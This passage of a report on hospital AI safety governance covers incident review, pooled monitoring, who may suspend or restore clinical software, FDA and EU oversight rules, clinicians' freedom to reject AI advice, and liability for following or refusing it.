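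Preserving evidence is the most valuable part of the proposal. Investigators at the Brigham and in Portland struggled to reconstruct rules edited years earlier, and a language model's answer may be impossible to reproduce after an update. But the intake form has 12 fields, and doctors in Riyadh often typed meaningless characters into a single comment box. Clinicians would be more likely to report problems if one click saved the input, output and version.

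There is very little evidence for the method itself. Two reviewers agreed on all 20 classifications of the five cases, but the cases were illustrations rather than investigations of real events, and the reviewers' initials match those of two authors. Even if the 20 judgements were independent, reviewers who agreed only 86% of the time would agree on all 20 about once in 20 attempts.

A review also starts only when someone notices a problem, so missing outputs will rarely reach the panel unless monitoring or an audit detects them. In all five examples, the remedy is mainly new checks, warnings or reviews. A panel that adds an alert after every case would worsen alert fatigue, so it should also consider whether to remove alerts and whether a rare error justifies another interruption.

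### Pooling results across hospitals

In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health organisations and technology companies, published voluntary guidance on AI. They advise hospitals to assign responsibility for AI tools, assess risk and bias, monitor quality after installation and report safety events confidentially. The advice covers much of the cycle above, but a small hospital may have too few staff and patients to carry it out.

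ECRI is working on a national alternative. In November 2026 its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, announced a contract with the FDA to help track AI devices in real use (Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI* (2026)). According to ECRI's formal announcement in December, it will analyse 12 months of performance data from a group of hospitals, publish the results on a public website and test selected devices in its laboratory. Hospital recruitment continues until March 2027. If data collection starts after that, the 12 months will not be complete until 2028.

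Pooling data across hospitals partly solves the problem of small numbers. In the earlier example, a hospital with 20 sepsis cases a month needed almost 11 months to detect a fall in sensitivity from 60% to 50%. Twenty such hospitals together would have enough cases in little more than two weeks. This works if a vendor's update makes the model worse everywhere. If one hospital's laboratory renames a test and the model fails only there, the fault will barely show in the average for all 20, so each hospital still needs its own figures. Hospitals that volunteer may also maintain their software better than most.

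The contract covers AI-enabled medical devices, of which the FDA has authorised more than 1,600, so it will not reveal faults in the ordinary rules that hospitals write for themselves. ECRI extended its older problem-reporting network to AI tools in August 2026. That network accepts a wider range of reports but depends on people noticing a fault.

### Who may override, suspend and restore

Schabacker doubts that a nominal human check gives much protection. A hospital can require a clinician to look at every X-ray that an AI tool has read, he said, but a brief glance does not show how often the clinician catches a serious error. He said a health system should also answer the question "Who has the authority?" before introducing a tool. Health Data Management divides that authority into decisions to override the tool immediately, suspend it across a unit and bring it back into use.

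An override affects one patient, and the clinician may have only seconds to decide. Asking for permission would cause delay without adding much information, because the clinician knows things about that patient that the software does not. Suspending the software affects every patient, including those for whom it is working, so the decision requires someone who can see more than one case. That person must also be available at night, because a nurse who suspects at 3 a.m. that the deterioration score has stopped working can't wait for a monthly committee meeting.

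The cases described earlier differed in who could suspend the software. Michigan paused its sepsis alerts after nurses complained. A regulator had the QRISK2 calculator disabled in practices across England. Staff in Spokane could not open the queue that held their patients' orders, and the VA had to wait for Cerner to change the system. A hospital that buys software run on a vendor's computers should therefore make sure that both the contract and the software allow it to switch the tool off or return to an earlier version.

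Suspending decision support can itself be unsafe. Lyell and colleagues found that students missed far more dangerous orders without decision support than with correct alerts. Switching off a whole drug-alert system over one broken rule would do more harm than the fault. The hospital should suspend the smallest part that contains the fault, such as one rule or the processing of one scanner's images.

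It must also tell users when a check has stopped working. The same students did worst when the software silently failed to warn them. If clinicians behaved the same way, telling them about the failure could reduce the share of dangerous orders they missed from 78% to 49%, even before anyone repaired the check. A notice in a weekly email would achieve much less, so the notice should appear on the ordering screen, where the missing alert would have been.

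Authority to suspend software is of little use if the hospital can no longer manage without it. A breast-screening programme that adopted the MASAI arrangement, which reduced radiologists' reading by 44%, would need them to do almost 80% more reading the day it switched the AI off. If it had already cut radiologists' posts, it would have to choose between a faulty tool and a growing queue of unread mammograms. Staff also forget how to work without computers. A Sydney nurse told Kinlay and colleagues that some younger staff found paper forms difficult when the system was down. A hospital should therefore practise suspending the software and decide in advance which work can wait.

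Restoring a system calls for more caution than suspending it, because a mistaken restoration creates a new silent malfunction just after staff have heard that the old one is fixed. Mahadevaiah and colleagues recommend repeating the vendor's minimum tests and some of the original acceptance tests before clinicians use the software again. The person who made the repair should not be the only one to approve it, since they may test only what they meant to change. For a fault that developed slowly, the hospital could also run the repaired software in shadow mode for a few weeks, if clinicians can safely manage without it for that long.

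## Clinicians' freedom to disagree: rules, surveys and mock trials

Regulators, employers and courts set the rules that apply when a clinician rejects the software's advice about a patient. American and European regulators both expect clinicians to check the advice and try to make checking possible, but they do much less to find out whether clinicians would notice a mistake.

### What the FDA leaves to the doctor

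In the US, software that helps diagnose or treat disease normally counts as a medical device, which the FDA regulates. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. The guidance is not legally binding, but it shows companies which products the FDA intends to oversee.

Software must meet four criteria to be exempt. The table applies them to the three systems from the hypothetical case of the woman on warfarin, using the FDA's examples of similar products.

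| To be exempt, software must | Warfarin alert | Deterioration score | CT tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid analysing medical images, or signals and patterns from tests or sensors | Meets | Fails if it uses hourly readings | Fails |
| Work from medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline | Meets | Fails if it uses hourly readings | Fails |
| Support a professional's decision without giving a specific diagnosis or instruction | Meets | Fails | Fails |
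| Let the professional independently review the basis for its advice | Meets if it gives enough information | Fails, because the decision is urgent | Fails, because the decision is urgent |

A company could therefore sell the warfarin alert without FDA review, but not the other two. The FDA also lists reminders about overdue tests as exempt if they meet the criterion on independent review. Most of the rule-based malfunctions described earlier involved these kinds of software.

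To meet that criterion, the maker must intend professionals to rely mainly on their own judgement. The FDA recommends that makers state which patients the software is for, what data it needs, and how they developed and tested it. The software should also flag any missing, corrupted or unexpected data for each patient. This could help clinicians spot some outputs that look plausible but are wrong, for example if a doctor saw that the software had no kidney results for a patient. But clinicians may not use the information. GPs could presumably read the form that the faulty QRISK2 calculator filled in, yet its errors lasted for years.

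The FDA assumes that professionals cannot properly review advice when a decision is urgent. The agency reasons that automation bias grows when people have too little time to consider other information. A tool that estimates the long-term risk of a heart attack may therefore be exempt from regulation, while one that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours is not.

*Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, a commentary from the law firm Cooley, objects to the FDA's claim that urgency makes automation bias worse. It argues that doctors make urgent decisions all the time, and that the FDA's only citation on automation bias is a 2004 article from an aeronautics institute. The FDA could have cited much better evidence, because experiments have since shown that wrong advice can mislead clinicians. But the experiments described earlier did not vary how much time clinicians had, so they do little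 to support the claim about urgency.

### What changed in 2026

Under its previous guidance, from September 2022, the FDA treated software as a device if it gave a single recommendation instead of a list of options. Covington, another law firm, points out that developers seemed to need a list even when only one option made clinical sense. Since January 2026 the FDA has said it will not enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if no other option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the remaining criteria. It has not explained how a developer should establish that only one option is appropriate.

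The FDA has kept its interpretation of the law and promised only not to enforce it, so it could reverse the policy without new legislation. Cooley nonetheless calls the policy a change of course.

One of the FDA's examples is software that recommends a particular antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. Those inputs don't include whether the patient takes warfarin, which can interact with antibiotics. A real product might use more data than this one-sentence example, but it shows how hard independent review can be, because the doctor has to judge the reasons on the screen and also notice which reasons are missing. If the software listed three antibiotics, the doctor would at least have to choose, though all three could interact with warfarin.

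The FDA has changed its reasoning about software for urgent decisions but still regulates most of the same products. In 2022 it held that such software did more than support a professional's judgement. Critics replied that the law did not mention urgency. The FDA now says that urgency prevents independent review. According to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026), the version of 6 January still contained some of the old wording, and the FDA issued a correction on 29 January.

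Makers also have more freedom in how they explain their software. The 2022 guidance recommended describing the algorithm's logic or methods, but the new version allows a summary of the general approach and advises against overloading the reader. This helps developers of language models, whose answers do not follow rules that anyone could list. The new guidance mentions AI once, as a technique that makers should disclose, although Covington complains that it doesn't address AI. It gives no specific advice about chatbots for clinicians.

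The exemption depends on what the maker intends clinicians to do, and the FDA doesn't require evidence that they do it. The agency says some developers may need to test usability, but it doesn't ask them to plant errors and count how many of those errors clinicians catch. In its examples of exempt software, the professional is "expected to have sufficient time and training". The FDA judges urgency by the patient's condition, not the clinician's workload, so it assumes that a GP with a full waiting room has time.

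Clinicians can also independently review only the advice they see. The FDA's definition of automation bias covers errors made because no prompt appeared, but a doctor cannot review the basis of a missing amiodarone reminder. For exempt software, the guidance therefore does not protect against the malfunctions clinicians are least likely to notice.

### Oversight under the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to watch for malfunctions and stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

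The EU AI Act classes most medical AI that needs an independent safety assessment under EU device law as high-risk. The Act does not generally cover software that only follows rules written by people, so it would not have applied to the amiodarone reminder.

These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The EU postponed them through its Digital Omnibus, which came into force in July 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, including medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

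Article 14 goes further than the FDA's exemption because it explicitly includes detecting malfunctions. However, a company can give overseers the means to detect a fault without showing that they would detect it. In the heart-sound experiment by Schlicker and colleagues, participants were free to reject every answer, yet few reported that the system had got worse. Awareness of automation bias may not be enough either, since the AI-trained doctors in Qazi's trial still did worse when the advice they received contained errors.

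Both sets of rules mainly ensure that clinicians can review advice. A stronger rule would require companies to test oversight as they test accuracy. For example, a company could introduce faults into a simulated ward, including missing alerts, and report how many the overseers found and how quickly. If they found few, the company would have to add automatic monitoring or limit what the system may do.

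### Is it worth reviewing every case?

The best argument for case-by-case review is that clinicians know things about a patient that the software does not. They can also be held to account, and patients seem to want them involved. KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* mentions new polling in which more adults were open to medical uses of AI if a human made the final check. In June 2026 the American Medical Association adopted policies that describe AI as an assistive tool, and its leaders presented physician oversight as essential.

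Critics reply that the check is often a formality. Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues argued in *The Lancet* in June 2026 that time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints often reduce oversight to cursory approval, according to Pakenham-Walsh's *Who's really in the loop?* (2026). They add that a single reviewer may miss harm to particular groups of patients, and that in poorer countries, where clinicians have very large patient loads, constant human review is unrealistic and may even add risk. The legal scholar Nicholson Price also thinks regulators rely too much on individual clinicians, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026).

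The *Lancet* article is a viewpoint, so it does not measure how often review is a formality. Evidence from the experiments described earlier is mixed, since intensive-care doctors stopped most unsafe doses but wrong estimates often misled junior radiology residents.

Other critics think that human review makes good software worse. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) points out that AI systems alone can outperform people using the same systems at complex medical reasoning tasks, but concedes that such tests do not reflect the breadth of clinical practice. A viewpoint in *JAMA* went further in August 2026, predicting that AI alone would probably provide better "cognitive" care than doctors with or without AI. Its authors include the head of a health-AI company and the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, according to TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework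 for physicians amid rapid tech progress*. Their financial interest does not make them wrong, but their prediction goes well beyond the evidence from the field trials described earlier. In the later Nairobi trial, a language model had no significant effect on treatment failure.

Human review may be worthwhile even if software is better than clinicians on average, because the software may malfunction. Suppose the software gives wrong advice in 5% of 1,000 cases, and clinicians correct 60% of the wrong advice but also reject 4% of the correct advice. They fix 30 errors and introduce 38, so patients would do slightly better without the review. Now suppose a silent malfunction raises the error rate to 30%. If clinicians correct and reject advice at the same rates, they fix 180 errors and introduce 28.

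In this example, review reduces the number of correct decisions by 8 per 1,000 cases on a normal day and increases it by 152 on a day when the software malfunctions. Review is worthwhile if the software malfunctions on more than one day in 20. But if clinicians correct only 20% of the wrong advice, the software would have to malfunction on nearly half of all days to justify the review. The value of a human check depends on how many errors people catch, which neither the FDA nor the EU requires anyone to measure.

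A hospital that detects malfunctions by other means can be more selective about human review. The AMA's voluntary framework of October 2026 suggests a similar approach for agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out clinical tasks with some independence. Its main principle is that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". According to Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, clinicians should ask what the AI does, what evidence supports it, what happens if it fails, what it may do and under whose oversight, and who is accountable.

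Under this approach, a hospital might let a CT tool decide the order in which radiologists read scans once local tests showed that it rarely missed a bleed. If the hospital bought a new scanner, the tool could not prioritize that machine's scans until it passed the tests again. This is more sensible than trusting a tool everywhere or requiring the same review for every use. But it is hard to reconcile with the AMA's June policies, under which AI should never make decisions autonomously.

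The case for giving a tool more authority depends on continuing evidence that the tool works, and this is its weak point. Many of the American hospitals surveyed in 2023 had not checked their predictive models on local patients. A hospital that cannot tell when a tool's performance has fallen has no basis for giving it more authority, and should keep the human check even though human checking has faults.

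### Nurses who need permission

The FDA and EU rules treat clinicians as able to reject advice, but some nurses say they cannot. National Nurses United, an American union, surveyed 1,042 registered nurses. Becker's Hospital Review, citing a June 2023 *Wall Street Journal* article, reports that 24% had received AI prompts to make choices they believed were not in patients' best interests. Of those nurses, 17% could override the algorithm, 31% could not, and 34% needed permission from a physician or supervisor.

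By these figures, about 250 nurses had received a prompt they thought wrong, and some 160 of them, roughly 16% of everyone surveyed, could not refuse it on their own authority. The union represents nurses in disputes with hospitals, and nurses with complaints may have been more likely to answer. The question covered both staffing and patient care, so some of the prompts may not have come from clinical decision support. The survey also cannot show whether the nurses or the software were right. It is still evidence that some nurses believe they have little discretion, and that belief alone could stop them from using what discretion they have.

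A hospital and its staff can understand the same rule differently. Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, received an alert that a patient might have sepsis. She was sure the algorithm had not accounted for his leukaemia. According to Beebe, hospital rules required her to follow the sepsis protocol unless a physician approved an exception, and she could face discipline if she overrode the alert and was wrong. She drew the patient's blood, although this carried a risk of infection and could add to his costs. The test was negative for sepsis.

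UC Davis disputes this account. The hospital told the newspaper that it recommends the blood test but does not require it, and that nurses should use their judgement and contact the physician. It also said that it disciplines nurses for an override only if they blatantly breach standards of care. The hospital's written protocol and disciplinary records would help settle the dispute.

The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because both involve a call to a physician. The hospital describes that call as part of clinical judgement, while Beebe describes it as asking for permission. Either way, if a busy physician takes an hour to call back, drawing the blood is easier than waiting.

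The alert may have been reasonable despite the negative test, because patients with leukaemia are prone to serious infections and even a useful sepsis model produces mostly false alerts. Beebe's more persuasive complaint is that she could not know why the algorithm had flagged the patient, so she could not check whether it had mistaken the effects of his cancer for signs of sepsis.

Jeff Breslin, who trains nurses at a Michigan hospital, told the *Journal* that newer nurses, by contrast, often trust the algorithm over their own observations. Clinicians also warned that penalties for overriding software would make staff rely on it more. Nurses who might have to justify every override have good reason to stop checking whether one is needed.

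Researchers at Columbia University designed a warning tool, Concern, that depends on nurses' judgement. It tracks how often nurses check a patient and what they write, including notes such as "seems off". When it rates a patient as at risk, it prompts the nurse to work out what is happening instead of starting a fixed protocol. Early results suggest that it warns of deterioration 5 to 26 hours earlier than traditional methods. But if nurses began to wait for the score before checking patients more often, the tool would lose the information it needs.

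### Doctors who feel free to disagree

Doctors seem less worried about losing authority, although the interview evidence is limited. For *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy*, Grosser, Sauerbach and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven physicians at two German hospitals who had used an AI tool that helps choose antibiotics for sepsis. Most did not expect AI to reduce their clinical autonomy. All of them thought physicians should remain the decision-makers, and some gave their legal accountability as a reason.

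They worried mostly about indirect pressure. One physician expected health insurers to push hospitals to follow AI because it might save money. Another said that a conflicting AI diagnosis would make them doubt their own. A colleague said that no AI could match their experience, so disagreement would not make them question themselves. Such confidence would protect patients from the software's mistakes, but it would harm them if the physician dismissed a correct diagnosis.

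The study was mainly a test of the interview questions, and the interviews lasted between 14 and 34 minutes. The physicians came from the project that had developed the tool and may have been unusually comfortable with it. They also described what they expected to happen, which is weaker evidence than a record of what they did when they disagreed.

A larger AMA survey, reported in *AI Usage Among Doctors Doubles as Confidence in Technology Grows* (2026), found that 88% of physicians were also concerned about skill loss, and 85% wanted to be consulted or directly involved when their organisation adopts AI. In the survey, 81% used AI in their work, but mostly to summarise research and write notes, so the figure gives little indication of how many rely on it for diagnosis or treatment. Physicians ranked clear rules on liability first among the regulatory measures that would increase their trust.

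### Blame for following and for refusing

A doctor can face a legal claim for following the software or for rejecting it, and often learns which choice was correct only afterwards:

| | The advice was right | The advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor followed it | Little reason for a claim | Patient may claim that the doctor should have checked |
| Doctor rejected it | Patient may claim that the doctor ignored a warning | Little reason for a claim, but more work for the doctor |

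Prictor uses a hypothetical case to analyse how Australian law applies to a doctor who follows wrong advice from software. The patient takes a drug with both alpha- and beta-blocking effects after a heart attack. The software classifies such drugs separately from ordinary beta-blockers, so it recommends adding a beta-blocker. The doctor agrees, and the patient dies at home three days later from an overdose of beta-blockers.

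A court would ask whether the doctor should have foreseen the risk, how likely harm was, and how much effort a precaution would have taken. Prictor thinks the court would probably find the doctor negligent, because checking a medication list is fairly easy. The doctor could argue that respected colleagues also rely on such software, but few experts would testify that relying on it absolutely is competent practice. Evidence that malfunctions are common would weaken the doctor's position by making the risk easier to foresee.

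The patient's family could also sue the software company, but they would first have to establish that the company owed the patient a duty of care. Courts already accept that doctors owe their patients this duty. Prictor concludes that clinicians have to be on guard against a system that is meant to help them. By the same reasoning, a court might be more lenient with a GP who relied on a wrong QRISK2 score, because finding that error would have been much harder than reading a medication list.

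Liability can also discourage a justified refusal. Toro-Tobon and colleagues describe an endocrinologist who thinks a thyroid nodule is benign although the AI tool classifies it as suspicious. Suppose 100 doctors face the same disagreement and 95 are right. If all 100 skip the biopsy, they spare 95 patients a needless procedure and delay five cancer diagnoses. Those five patients have an obvious reason to sue, and their records contain the AI warning that the doctor rejected. If all 100 order the biopsy, 95 patients undergo it unnecessarily, but few are likely to sue unless something goes wrong.

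An experiment with mock jurors suggests that the order in which a radiologist reads a scan and sees the AI's result affects blame. In 2026, researchers asked 282 people to judge a radiologist in a case where an AI tool had flagged the scan. Nearly 75% found fault with the radiologist who read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist read it both before and after. If half the participants judged each version, a gap this large would very rarely occur by chance.

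The result gives radiologists a legal reason to read each scan before they see the AI's output, although more than half of the mock jurors still blamed a radiologist who had done so. Real juries hear experts from both sides and discuss the case, so the percentages may be different in court. The clinical reason for reading first is weaker, because the experiments described earlier have not established that it prevents errors. If the extra reading took one minute per scan, a department with 1,500 head scans a month would need another 25 hours of radiologists' work each month.

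In November 2026 the AMA decided to campaign for laws that would protect physicians who choose not to use an AI tool or decline its advice. NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports that the AMA also wants the vendor, manufacturer or distributor to be liable when a defective product harms a patient. The proposal would help the endocrinologist, but protecting every refusal would go too far. In the later Nairobi trial, most of the red-alert advice was sound, but experts considered most of the officers' responses to it unjustified. A law should protect clinicians who can give a clinical reason for refusing advice, and leave patients a remedy when a clinician ignores a sound warning without looking at it.

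Making vendors liable would help a doctor who reasonably followed wrong advice, if the patient could prove the product was defective. It would not cover the many rules that hospitals write or adapt themselves. Abulibdeh and colleagues propose moving responsibility from clinicians to the organisations that design and use AI, which would include hospitals. The AMA's October framework would divide accountability according to each party's control, knowledge of the risk and ability to prevent harm. Under that principle, the Brigham would bear most of the responsibility for its amiodarone rule, because its doctors could not see or repair the fault.

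### What clinicians need in order to refuse

According to KFF, California passed a law in 2026 requiring health facilities to ensure that clinicians keep their independent judgement when they use clinical AI. A hospital could nominally comply with such a law by adding one sentence to a policy, but clinicians can reject the AI's advice on an ordinary shift only if the hospital gives them the time, information and support they need. The commentary summarised by Duke Health recommends planning for this from a system's purchase to its retirement, rather than relying on individual vigilance.

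Clinicians first need enough time to check alerts. If a hospital expects a nurse to spend ten minutes on each deterioration alert and sends 30 alerts to a ward in one shift, that is five hours of work. The hospital must then provide the staff, reduce the alerts or accept that nobody will check most of them. Managers can time a sample of reviews to see whether nurses are checking the alerts. If nurses close most alerts within three seconds, the hospital should not count those reviews as a safeguard.

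Clinicians also need access to the data behind the advice. A nurse in Beebe's position should be able to see which measurements raised the sepsis score, when staff took them, and whether the model accounts for leukaemia. An explanation written by the software is a poor substitute because it may give persuasive reasons for a wrong answer. Radiologists need to see the original images, so they should be able to remove the AI's marks with one click.

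Refusing advice should take about as much effort as accepting it. If a doctor can accept with one click but has to write a paragraph to refuse, tired doctors will sometimes accept advice they disagree with. The Pennsylvania near-block showed that an awkward override can delay treatment a patient needs. For most advice, a short menu of reasons and an optional comment should be enough. Where a nurse must consult a physician, the hospital could let the nurse postpone the recommended step for a fixed time and set a deadline for the physician to respond.

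Protection from reprisal has to cover refusals that turn out to be wrong, if they were reasonable at the time. A nurse who is protected only when later tests prove her right will probably follow the software. Hospitals can put this protection in writing and check whether staff believe it. Checking matters because UC Davis and Beebe described the same workplace so differently. Professional regulators matter too, because they can discipline clinicians independently of an employer. In October 2026, the Federation of State Medical Boards began work on recommendations for American boards that oversee the use of clinical AI.

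Finally, someone has to review the disagreements. If five nurses on a cancer ward reject sepsis alerts in one month and all five mention leukaemia in their comments, the model may be misjudging patients with leukaemia. Each nurse sees one odd alert, but a reviewer who reads all five comments can ask the analysts to test the model on earlier leukaemia patients. The reviewer should tell the nurses what the analysts found, or the nurses may stop writing comments.

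The reviewer should also examine a random sample of cases in which the clinician accepted the advice or the software gave none. A hospital that reviews only the cases in which clinicians rejected the advice makes disagreement riskier than agreement, and it misses cases in which the clinician and the software made the same mistake.
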